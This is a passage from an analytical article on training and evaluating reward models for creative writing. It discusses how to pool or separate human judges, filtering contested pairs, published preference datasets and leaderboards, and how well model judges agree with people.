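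Real pairs vary around these averages, so a mixed panel would still produce informative labels where both groups prefer the same text. A reward model trained on the pooled data would therefore learn mostly the preferences that experts and general readers share, and much less about the qualities they disagree about.

### A reward model for each pool

An alternative is to train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the general readers' choices. This assumes that people within each group broadly share a standard and that the two groups have different standards. The developer can then see where the models disagree, decide which one should guide training, and change that decision later without collecting new labels.

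Splitting the data by pool leaves each model with less to learn from. If experts supply a fifth of 10,000 judgements, their model has only 2,000. A developer can reduce the problem by training one shared model that also receives the judge's pool as an input. This model can learn from everyone that a story should make sense, and learn separately how much each pool dislikes a cliché.

Averaging the two models' scores gives the experts more influence, because they agree more and agreement spreads Bradley–Terry scores further apart. In the example, the experts' model would score A 0.99 below B and the general readers' model would score A 0.28 above B, so the plain average puts A 0.36 below B. The developer may want the experts to have more influence. If not, the developer can standardise each model's scores over a large set of stories before averaging them.

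None of the studies described here trained separate and pooled reward models on the same creative-writing judgements and compared the results. The argument for separate models relies on the evidence that pools of judges differ and on the arithmetic above. It is strong when the pools prefer opposite texts, but when their averages nearly match, as they did for professional writers and creativity students judging short stories, pooling gives the model more data with little drawback.

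### Predicting how judges will split

A developer can also train a model to predict the share of judges who will choose each text. The Bradley–Terry loss already does this if the developer enters each judge's choice separately. Here, though, the developer treats a predicted split of 55 to 45 as a finding about how judges divide over the pair, rather than as weak evidence that the first text is better.

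Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gathered judgements that could test such predictions. They took open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and 58% of these requests asked for creative content. In a smaller set, 25 people judged each example, for 31,250 judgements in total. Reward models and model judges matched the human ratings less well when people's preferences diverged, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. The researchers blame methods that assume a single shared idea of quality.

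That is plausible, but some of the drop would occur even with a perfect reward model. When two answers are about equally good, which one gets the higher average depends heavily on chance, which no model can predict. The finding shows that reward models are least dependable on contested answers, but not how much better they would do if developers trained them on the full range of judgements.

Measuring a split takes many judges. If a pool is evenly divided, 25 judgements estimate the share for one pair to within about 20 percentage points, and five judgements to within about 44. A training set doesn't need 25 judgements on every pair, because the model can learn from single judgements on many similar pairs. But the developer does need a smaller test set with many judges per pair to check the predicted splits.

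A predicted split doesn't show which readers are on each side. If half the readers love a story, the useful next step is to find out which half, so that the model can write that kind of story for them.

### Models of individual judges

Personalised reward models predict the choices of one person. They treat disagreement between people as a difference in taste, and they suit a writing assistant that serves the same user for months. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* tested a version of this approach on the 48 stories from *Art or Artifice?*, using five of the 14 questions. Three experts answered each question about each story, which gave 720 verdicts.

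The researchers trained models of four sizes to predict an expert's yes-or-no verdict. With ordinary training, kappa between the predictions and the experts' verdicts was between .11 and .17. Their own method adds a number that measures how much an expert's written explanation changes the model's assessment of the story, and it raised kappa to between .36 and .43. In a harder test, the researchers trained on four questions and predicted answers to a fifth, and their method raised kappa from at most .24 to between .40 and .51.

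These gains are hard to interpret because the model may have had the experts' explanations during testing. The formula for the added number includes the expert's explanation, which the expert writes after reaching a verdict and which can reveal it, as "the ending is a cliché" does. The paper's account of testing mentions only the story and the question as inputs, but that doesn't settle whether the model also had the explanations. If it did, the result shows that a model can recover a verdict from the reasons for it, which is much easier than predicting a verdict on a new story.

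The model also may not have learned the individual experts' tastes. It identified experts by a number from 1 to 3, but ten experts had judged the stories, in groups of three. Unless the researchers matched the numbers to people across stories, "expert 2" could have been several different judges.

Personalisation is worthwhile only if individual tastes are stable. In the study of literary imitations, any two general readers agreed on about 55% of prompted pairs on average, which could mean that readers have firm but different preferences or that many chose almost at random. Showing readers the same pairs again would distinguish these explanations. If they repeat their own choices 85% of the time, there is a lot of individual taste to model, but if they do so only 55% of the time, a personalised model will mostly learn noise.

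### Throwing away contested pairs

Some developers avoid the problem by keeping only the pairs on which judges agree. *Rewarding Creativity* did this with the votes of several models. The remaining labels are cleaner, but they are not a fair sample of the comparisons that the reward model will be given.

Suppose a developer keeps a pair only if five judges are unanimous. When the pool of judges splits 90 to 10, about 59% of pairs survive. When it splits 60 to 40, only 9% survive, and in about one in eight of those the judges have all chosen the less popular text. The filter removes most close pairs and makes the rest look more certain than they are.

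Close pairs are likely to be common when both texts come from language models. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above .8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored .1 to .2. During training, a reward model has to rank such near-duplicates. If it has learned only from obvious pairs, it will still score close ones, but nobody will have checked whether those scores are meaningful.

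Filtering also removes some kinds of writing more than others. In the study of children's ideas by Dumas and colleagues, judges disagreed more about answers by younger children. They generally agreed more about original answers, but not about highly original ones from students in gifted programmes. Keeping only the answers judges agreed on would have discarded a disproportionate share of that last group. If the same pattern holds for stories, filtering could remove some of the most inventive ones.

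A developer who kept only the pairs on which the expert majority and the general-reader majority agree would also lose more than a third of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's prompted pairs, including every pair whose label depends on which pool is used.

Filtering out contested pairs is sometimes reasonable. A test set with clear answers can show whether a reward model has learned the basics, provided the developer also reports its accuracy on the contested pairs. Developers should also remove pairs that drew contradictory judgements because of a technical fault, such as a missing paragraph. For training, it is usually better to keep the contested pairs and enter every judge's choice, since a three-to-two vote already affects the scores much less than a unanimous one.

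### What to record

A developer can use individual choices to compute a majority vote, a weighted average or a separate label for each pool, but can't recover the choices from the result. If a dataset contains only the winning text, its users can't switch to a different method later. Storing the individual judgements costs almost nothing compared with collecting them.

| Record for each judgement | What it makes possible |
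|---|---|
| A code that identifies the judge | Estimating severity, consistency and individual taste |
| The judge's pool, training and reading habits | Separating or reweighting pools |
| The choice, its strength and any tie | Computing a different combined label later |
| The prompt, both texts and the models that wrote them | Checking whether old labels still apply to new models |
| The exact question and any rubric | Keeping answers to different questions apart |
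| Left or right position, place in the session and time taken | Finding position bias, fatigue and skimming |
| Whether the judge had seen the pair before | Telling settled taste from random choice |

Every judge should also see some pairs that other judges see. Fifty shared pairs, chosen at random and spread over the project, would let the developer directly compare judges who otherwise never read the same text. The developer could also use them to check whether a pool's standard is drifting as its members read more AI writing.

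Codes protect judges' anonymity less well when the pool is small. A record describing a prize-winning poet who teaches at a particular university may identify the judge even without a name. The developer can keep such details private for use in the analysis and publish broader categories, such as "published poet", alongside the individual choices.

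## What existing datasets and reward models have learned

A reward model learns whatever preferences its labels contain, and researchers have labelled creative writing in very different ways. *LitBench* uses upvotes from Reddit. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to score texts for the WritingPreferenceBench test set. For *Rewarding Creativity*, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba hired screenwriters. The data company Surge AI pays professional writers to compare models for a leaderboard, Hemingway-bench. MultiPref covers general requests to chatbots, but it is the only one of the five in which crowd workers and experts judged the same answers.

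| Dataset | Judges | Judgements behind each label | Instructions | Method of combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit users | At least 10 upvotes per story | None | The story with more upvotes wins |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 11 trained annotators | Three | Score each text from 0 to 3 on a rubric | Two of three agree, with a score gap of at least 1 |
| Rewarding Creativity | Professional screenwriters | Not stated | Choose the better story | A single choice |
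| Hemingway-bench | Professional writers | Not stated | Rate overall quality and eight aspects of it | A score for each model |
| MultiPref | Two crowd workers and two experts | Four | Preference on a five-point scale | Individual answers kept |

### Upvotes as labels

*LitBench* cites Amabile's 1982 paper as evidence that expert writers agree closely about poetry and prose. But its own labels come from Reddit users who weren't chosen for their expertise and weren't asked to read both stories in a pair. They also didn't judge independently, because Reddit ranks stories partly by votes and an early lead attracts more readers.

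To make the votes more informative, the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and those that were very short or very long. They then paired stories written for the same prompt, but only if the upvote totals differed by at least 25% and the story with more upvotes had appeared later. A later story has had less time to collect votes, so its lead is more likely to reflect what readers thought of it. Because the winning story was longer in 65% of the pairs, the researchers also removed pairs until the winner was longer in only half of them.

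This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing. A small reward model trained on the filtered set did better than the same model trained on larger sets with less filtering. Trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, the model levelled off at 65% accuracy. Trained on more than a million pairs with the timing rule but without the length correction, it reached 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

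Some of the remaining labels are weak. For example, a story with 14 upvotes can be labeled better than one with 10. If 24 readers had each chosen between the two stories by tossing a coin, one story would have led by at least four votes 54% of the time.

The best reward models matched 78% of the test labels. The best model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched 73%, and small models used as judges without further training matched between 58% and 66%. These 2025 results are weak evidence of what current models could do. The comparison also favours the reward models, which had trained on tens of thousands of votes from the same forum.

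A separate experiment tested whether the reward model's ratings also matched human preferences for AI writing. The researchers used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the best and worst. Forty-six crowd workers compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 judging each one. They chose the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. That is a small margin for the top and bottom of 64 stories. But by the earlier formulas, even a perfect predictor of the general readers' consensus in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary imitations would have matched one reader on only about 63% of pairs.

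The researchers read 50 pairs to find out what the voters liked. The winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while many losers were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish losers from winners. The reward model has probably learned the taste of one forum, where stories that end on a good joke do well. That taste is a reasonable target for short, entertaining fiction but a doubtful one for a quiet literary story. Upvotes also can't show what an editor would have preferred.

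### A filter that produces agreement

WritingPreferenceBench avoids the problems of a public vote. Two creative writing instructors planned prompts in 51 categories, from poetry and fantasy to product manuals, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. Four annotators scored the English texts and seven the Chinese ones, on a scale where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 1 meant formulaic. The final set contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses.

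Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of its three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. They measured agreement during training but published no figure for it. Agreement calculated on the final pairs would be misleading because the filter selects for it.

As an extreme case, suppose three annotators gave every text a random score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the one-point gap applied to their average scores. About 35% of pairs would still pass both tests. On those pairs, 91% of the individual preferences (leaving out ties) would agree with the label, even though the scores had nothing to do with the quality of the texts.

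One reward model matched 82% of the real labels in English, so the real labels can't be mostly noise. But nobody can tell from the published pairs how often the annotators would agree on a new pair. Filtering out close pairs also makes the test easier.

The WritingPreferenceBench paper describes its texts as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap in averages. *LitBench* balanced length within its pairs, but WritingPreferenceBench apparently did not. The score of a rule that always picks the longer text would be a useful baseline.

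The abstract reports that generative reward models, which read both texts and write a verdict, reach 81.8% accuracy, but that figure comes from one model in one language. The table gives the results for all seven reward models. The four in the lower rows are scalar reward models, which give each text a number.

| Reward model | Output | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning and a verdict | 81.8% | 73.3% |
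| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning and a verdict | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning and a verdict | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | A number | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | A number | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | A number | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | A number | 46.8% | 51.2% |

In English, the best scalar model did as well as one of the generative models and better than another. The two models at the bottom have identical English results in all eight genres, so one row was probably copied by mistake. AceMath was built for mathematics, so its poor results on fiction are weak evidence about scalar reward models in general.

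Ying and colleagues conclude that current training methods mostly teach reward models to spot objective errors. That may be true of these models, but the scalar model in *LitBench* reached 78% accuracy after training on preferences between stories. The poor results here may therefore come more from the models' training data than from their design.

The paper also stresses how much each model's accuracy varies by genre, with results in Chinese poetry ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Those figures are 2 and 9 out of 11, and most other results for Chinese poetry are also multiples of one-eleventh. Eleven poems are too few to show whether a model is good or bad at judging poetry.

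### Does reasoning help?

*Beyond Correctness* recommends reward models that reason before they judge, but *LitBench* found that reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. *LitBench* has the better-controlled comparison, because it trained the same base models on the same pairs with and without reasoning. The models in *Beyond Correctness* differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned.

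The type of training may explain the conflict. *LitBench* trained its reasoning models to imitate explanations that GPT-4.1 had written for the Reddit labels. A fluent explanation of why a story won can easily miss the real reason, so a model trained on such explanations may learn to produce convincing reasons for choosing the wrong story.

*Rewarding Creativity* first trained a reward model to imitate explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rewarded it for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasoning it used. Accuracy on 500 pairs judged by screenwriters was 63.1% after the first step and 68.3% after the second. Scalar reward models of the same size reached 54.1%. However, the paper gives two accounts of the training labels. The main text describes more than 4,000 choices by screenwriters plus labels from model judges, while an appendix attributes the preference data for both kinds of reward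 model to language models. The gain from the second step is therefore easier to interpret than the lead over the scalar models.

Reasoning does little to help model judges that have had no such training. In *Beyond Correctness*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched 48.1% of the English labels, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, matched 68.7%. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. It matched 63.9% of the labels with reasoning and 61.6% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

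Developers would probably gain most by rewarding a model's reasoning when it leads to a verdict that matches the human choice. The most direct test would be to try this on the *LitBench* pairs, which nobody has done yet.

### Professional writers as judges

Hemingway-bench is closer to CAT in its choice of judges. According to Surge AI, the judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors who had already done well on hundreds of writing and evaluation tasks for the company. They made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which models had written the responses. For each comparison, they scored overall quality and eight aspects of it, such as creativity, coherence and humour, and explained their preference.

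The prompts mix creative, business and everyday writing, from Beat poetry to emails to landlords. A good poet may have no special skill at judging a marketing email. In describing its method, the company doesn't explain how it matched writers to prompts, how many writers judged each pair or how often they agreed. Asking judges to score eight aspects alongside overall quality also pushes them towards a common list of criteria, which CAT avoids.

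Surge AI sells human judgement, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that automated graders fail, and its *Hemingway-bench* page advertises the company's training data. Surge AI reports that the automated grader behind another leaderboard, EQ-Bench, agreed with Surge AI's writers "as little as 43% of the time". That figure is the worst case, so the typical agreement may have been higher.

Its examples are still useful because anyone can read the stories and check the writers' complaints. One prompt asked for a story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A writer rejected one response because it used four metaphors in its first five sentences and continued until long after college. The story does contain many comparisons, but the automated grader preferred it on seven of nine criteria, including coherence.

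The leaderboard lists 35 entries, led by Claude Fable 5 with a score of 1,118. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, its lead of 43 points over second-placed Gemini 3.6 Flash means it would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. The 13 entries from second place to joint twelfth lie within 37 points of one another, so the highest of them would win only about 55% of its comparisons with the lowest. The writers' judgements clearly separate weak models from strong ones, but a different panel could rank these 13 entries in a different order.

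### Why stable rankings don't make labels safe

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested whether changing the panel changes the result, using 10,461 MultiPref comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a pool's majority label often depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two members of each pair agreed with each other. The crowd workers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, and on another 14.4% one pair called a tie while the other chose a winner.

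Yet the crowd workers and the experts ranked the six models in the same order. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places even though changing the pool moved their win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha estimates that the same shifts would displace at least one model in 86% of ten-model leaderboards and in almost every twenty-model leaderboard.

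Even a large leaderboard with a perfectly stable order wouldn't show that the labels are safe to train on. A ranking uses only each model's total wins, so reversed labels can cancel out. A reward model learns from the text attached to each label, and the reversals may follow a pattern in that text.

Suppose models X and Y each write ornate prose half the time and plain prose half the time. Crowd workers always prefer ornate prose, and experts always prefer plain. When the styles match, both pools choose X 60% of the time. X then wins 55% of all comparisons in either pool, so both rank X above Y. But the pools give opposite labels on every pair with one ornate and one plain text, which is half the dataset. Reward models trained on the two sets of labels would push a language model toward opposite styles.

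The 9.2% alone does not show such a difference in taste. If both pools shared one standard and judges split 82 to 18 on every comparison, two unanimous pairs of judges would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. To separate taste from chance, Jha would have needed at least four judges from each pool, enough to compare two pairs from the same pool.

Jha also found that three model judges sided with the crowd more often than with the experts.

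| Model judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These figures are low partly because a tie counts as a third possible answer. The lean towards the crowd fits the earlier study of five-sentence stories, in which model judges shared the general readers' preferences. Here, though, the crowd's labels may be more consistent than the experts', which would raise any judge's agreement with the crowd. Jha rejects noise in the model judges as the explanation, because the most consistent judge leaned least towards the crowd, but does not settle on another cause.

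The order of the answers and the output format had larger effects than the pool. Swapping the order reversed the models' preferences on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When one model replied with a bare digit instead of a short structured record, its answer stayed the same only 47% of the time. Anyone who reports a model judge's agreement with people should therefore average the results over both orders and describe the output format.

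### Model judges and human ratings

Recent comparisons have found modest agreement between models' and humans' creativity ratings. Lyu and colleagues had six models rate 1,103 workplace and environmental ideas that three trained human judges had also rated. The models' correlations with the human ratings ranged from .41 to .52. By the earlier conversion, a model with a correlation of .52 would put about 67% of pairs of ideas in the same order as the average human rating.

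Averaging all six models gave a correlation of .50, slightly lower than the best model alone. The models probably made many of the same errors, so adding models was a poor substitute for adding people.

The results are worse for stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared human ratings of 100 AI stories and 100 human stories with those of one open-weight model judge. People rated the AI and human stories almost equally for creativity, at 3.27 and 3.16 out of 5. The model judge gave every AI story a 5. It would have been useless as a reward model because it couldn't rank any AI story above another.

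The same judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90, so most of those received the top mark too. Its creativity scores had a rank correlation of .23 with people's. The correlation was .31 for elaboration, which partly depends on length and detail, and .01 for surprise. The study used only one model judge, so the clustering of scores near the top may be specific to that model or its prompt. Asking the judge to choose between two stories might also have produced more useful answers.

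However, pairwise choices alone do not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues asked models to choose between the texts in their WritingPreferenceBench sample and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. GPT-4o-mini matched 51% of the labels, GPT-5.2 matched 53% and GLM-5.1 matched 59%. Giving the models a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57%, but changed the other results by little more than a percentage point. The labels came from a rubric, so one might have expected a rubric to help.

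The next table sets the best results from the three pairwise datasets side by side.

| Source of the labels | Best reward model | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit upvotes | 78% | 73% |
| Trained annotators, English | 82% | 69% |
| Trained annotators, Chinese | 73% | 63% |
| Screenwriters | 68% | 62% |

These results don't establish that screenwriters are harder to predict than Reddit users, because the texts, filters and amount of training data all differed, and nobody published the accuracy that a perfect predictor could have reached. Comparisons within a row are more informative, and the reward model did better in every row.

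An imperfect reward model can still improve a writing model, though training with it risks over-optimisation. In *Rewarding Creativity*, people preferred stories from a model trained with the 68% reward model over Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59% of comparisons, and preferred Gemini's in 25%.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising, but the model's win rate against its original version stalled between 55% and 65%. When they trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept improving, while overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

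To fix this, they had a frozen copy of the original model compare stories in pairs, and added a new criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and preferred the new model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently favoured the new model 70.5% of the time, they would have all agreed on only about 38%, so they evidently shared a view of which stories had improved.

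GPT-5.2 gave the new model a similar win rate, 73.9%, on another set of prompts. But as with matching leaderboards, GPT-5.2 and the annotators could have preferred the new model equally often while disagreeing about which stories were good.

### Reporting accuracy for each pool

A developer can check whose taste a reward model has learned by having two groups, such as editors and general readers, judge the same test pairs, then reporting the model's accuracy separately for each group. A single combined figure can hide a large difference. On the prompted pairs in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, a rule that always chose the human text would have matched the expert majority 83% of the time and the general readers' majority 44% of the time, for an average accuracy of 63%.

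Each figure also needs a ceiling, because judges' choices are partly random. If two judges from a pool agree on a share $A$ of pairs, the earlier formulas give the accuracy of a perfect predictor of that pool's consensus when tested against one judge at a time:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\sin\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)}$$

For the prompted literary imitations, experts agreed with each other about 77% of the time and general readers about 55%, which puts the ceilings on a reward model's accuracy at 83% and 63%. A model that scored 63% against both groups would have learned the general readers' consensus almost perfectly but the experts' rather badly.

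Results should be reported separately for the pairs on which the crowd majority and the expert majority disagree. On such pairs in MultiPref, one of Jha's model judges matched the crowd on 46% of comparisons, the experts on 34%, and neither on the rest. A reward model with the same lean would train models toward the crowd's taste, even if the developer had chosen it for its overall accuracy.

Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points with 500 test pairs and about two with 2,000. The pairs should be new stories from the model in training, and some pairs should be close in quality.
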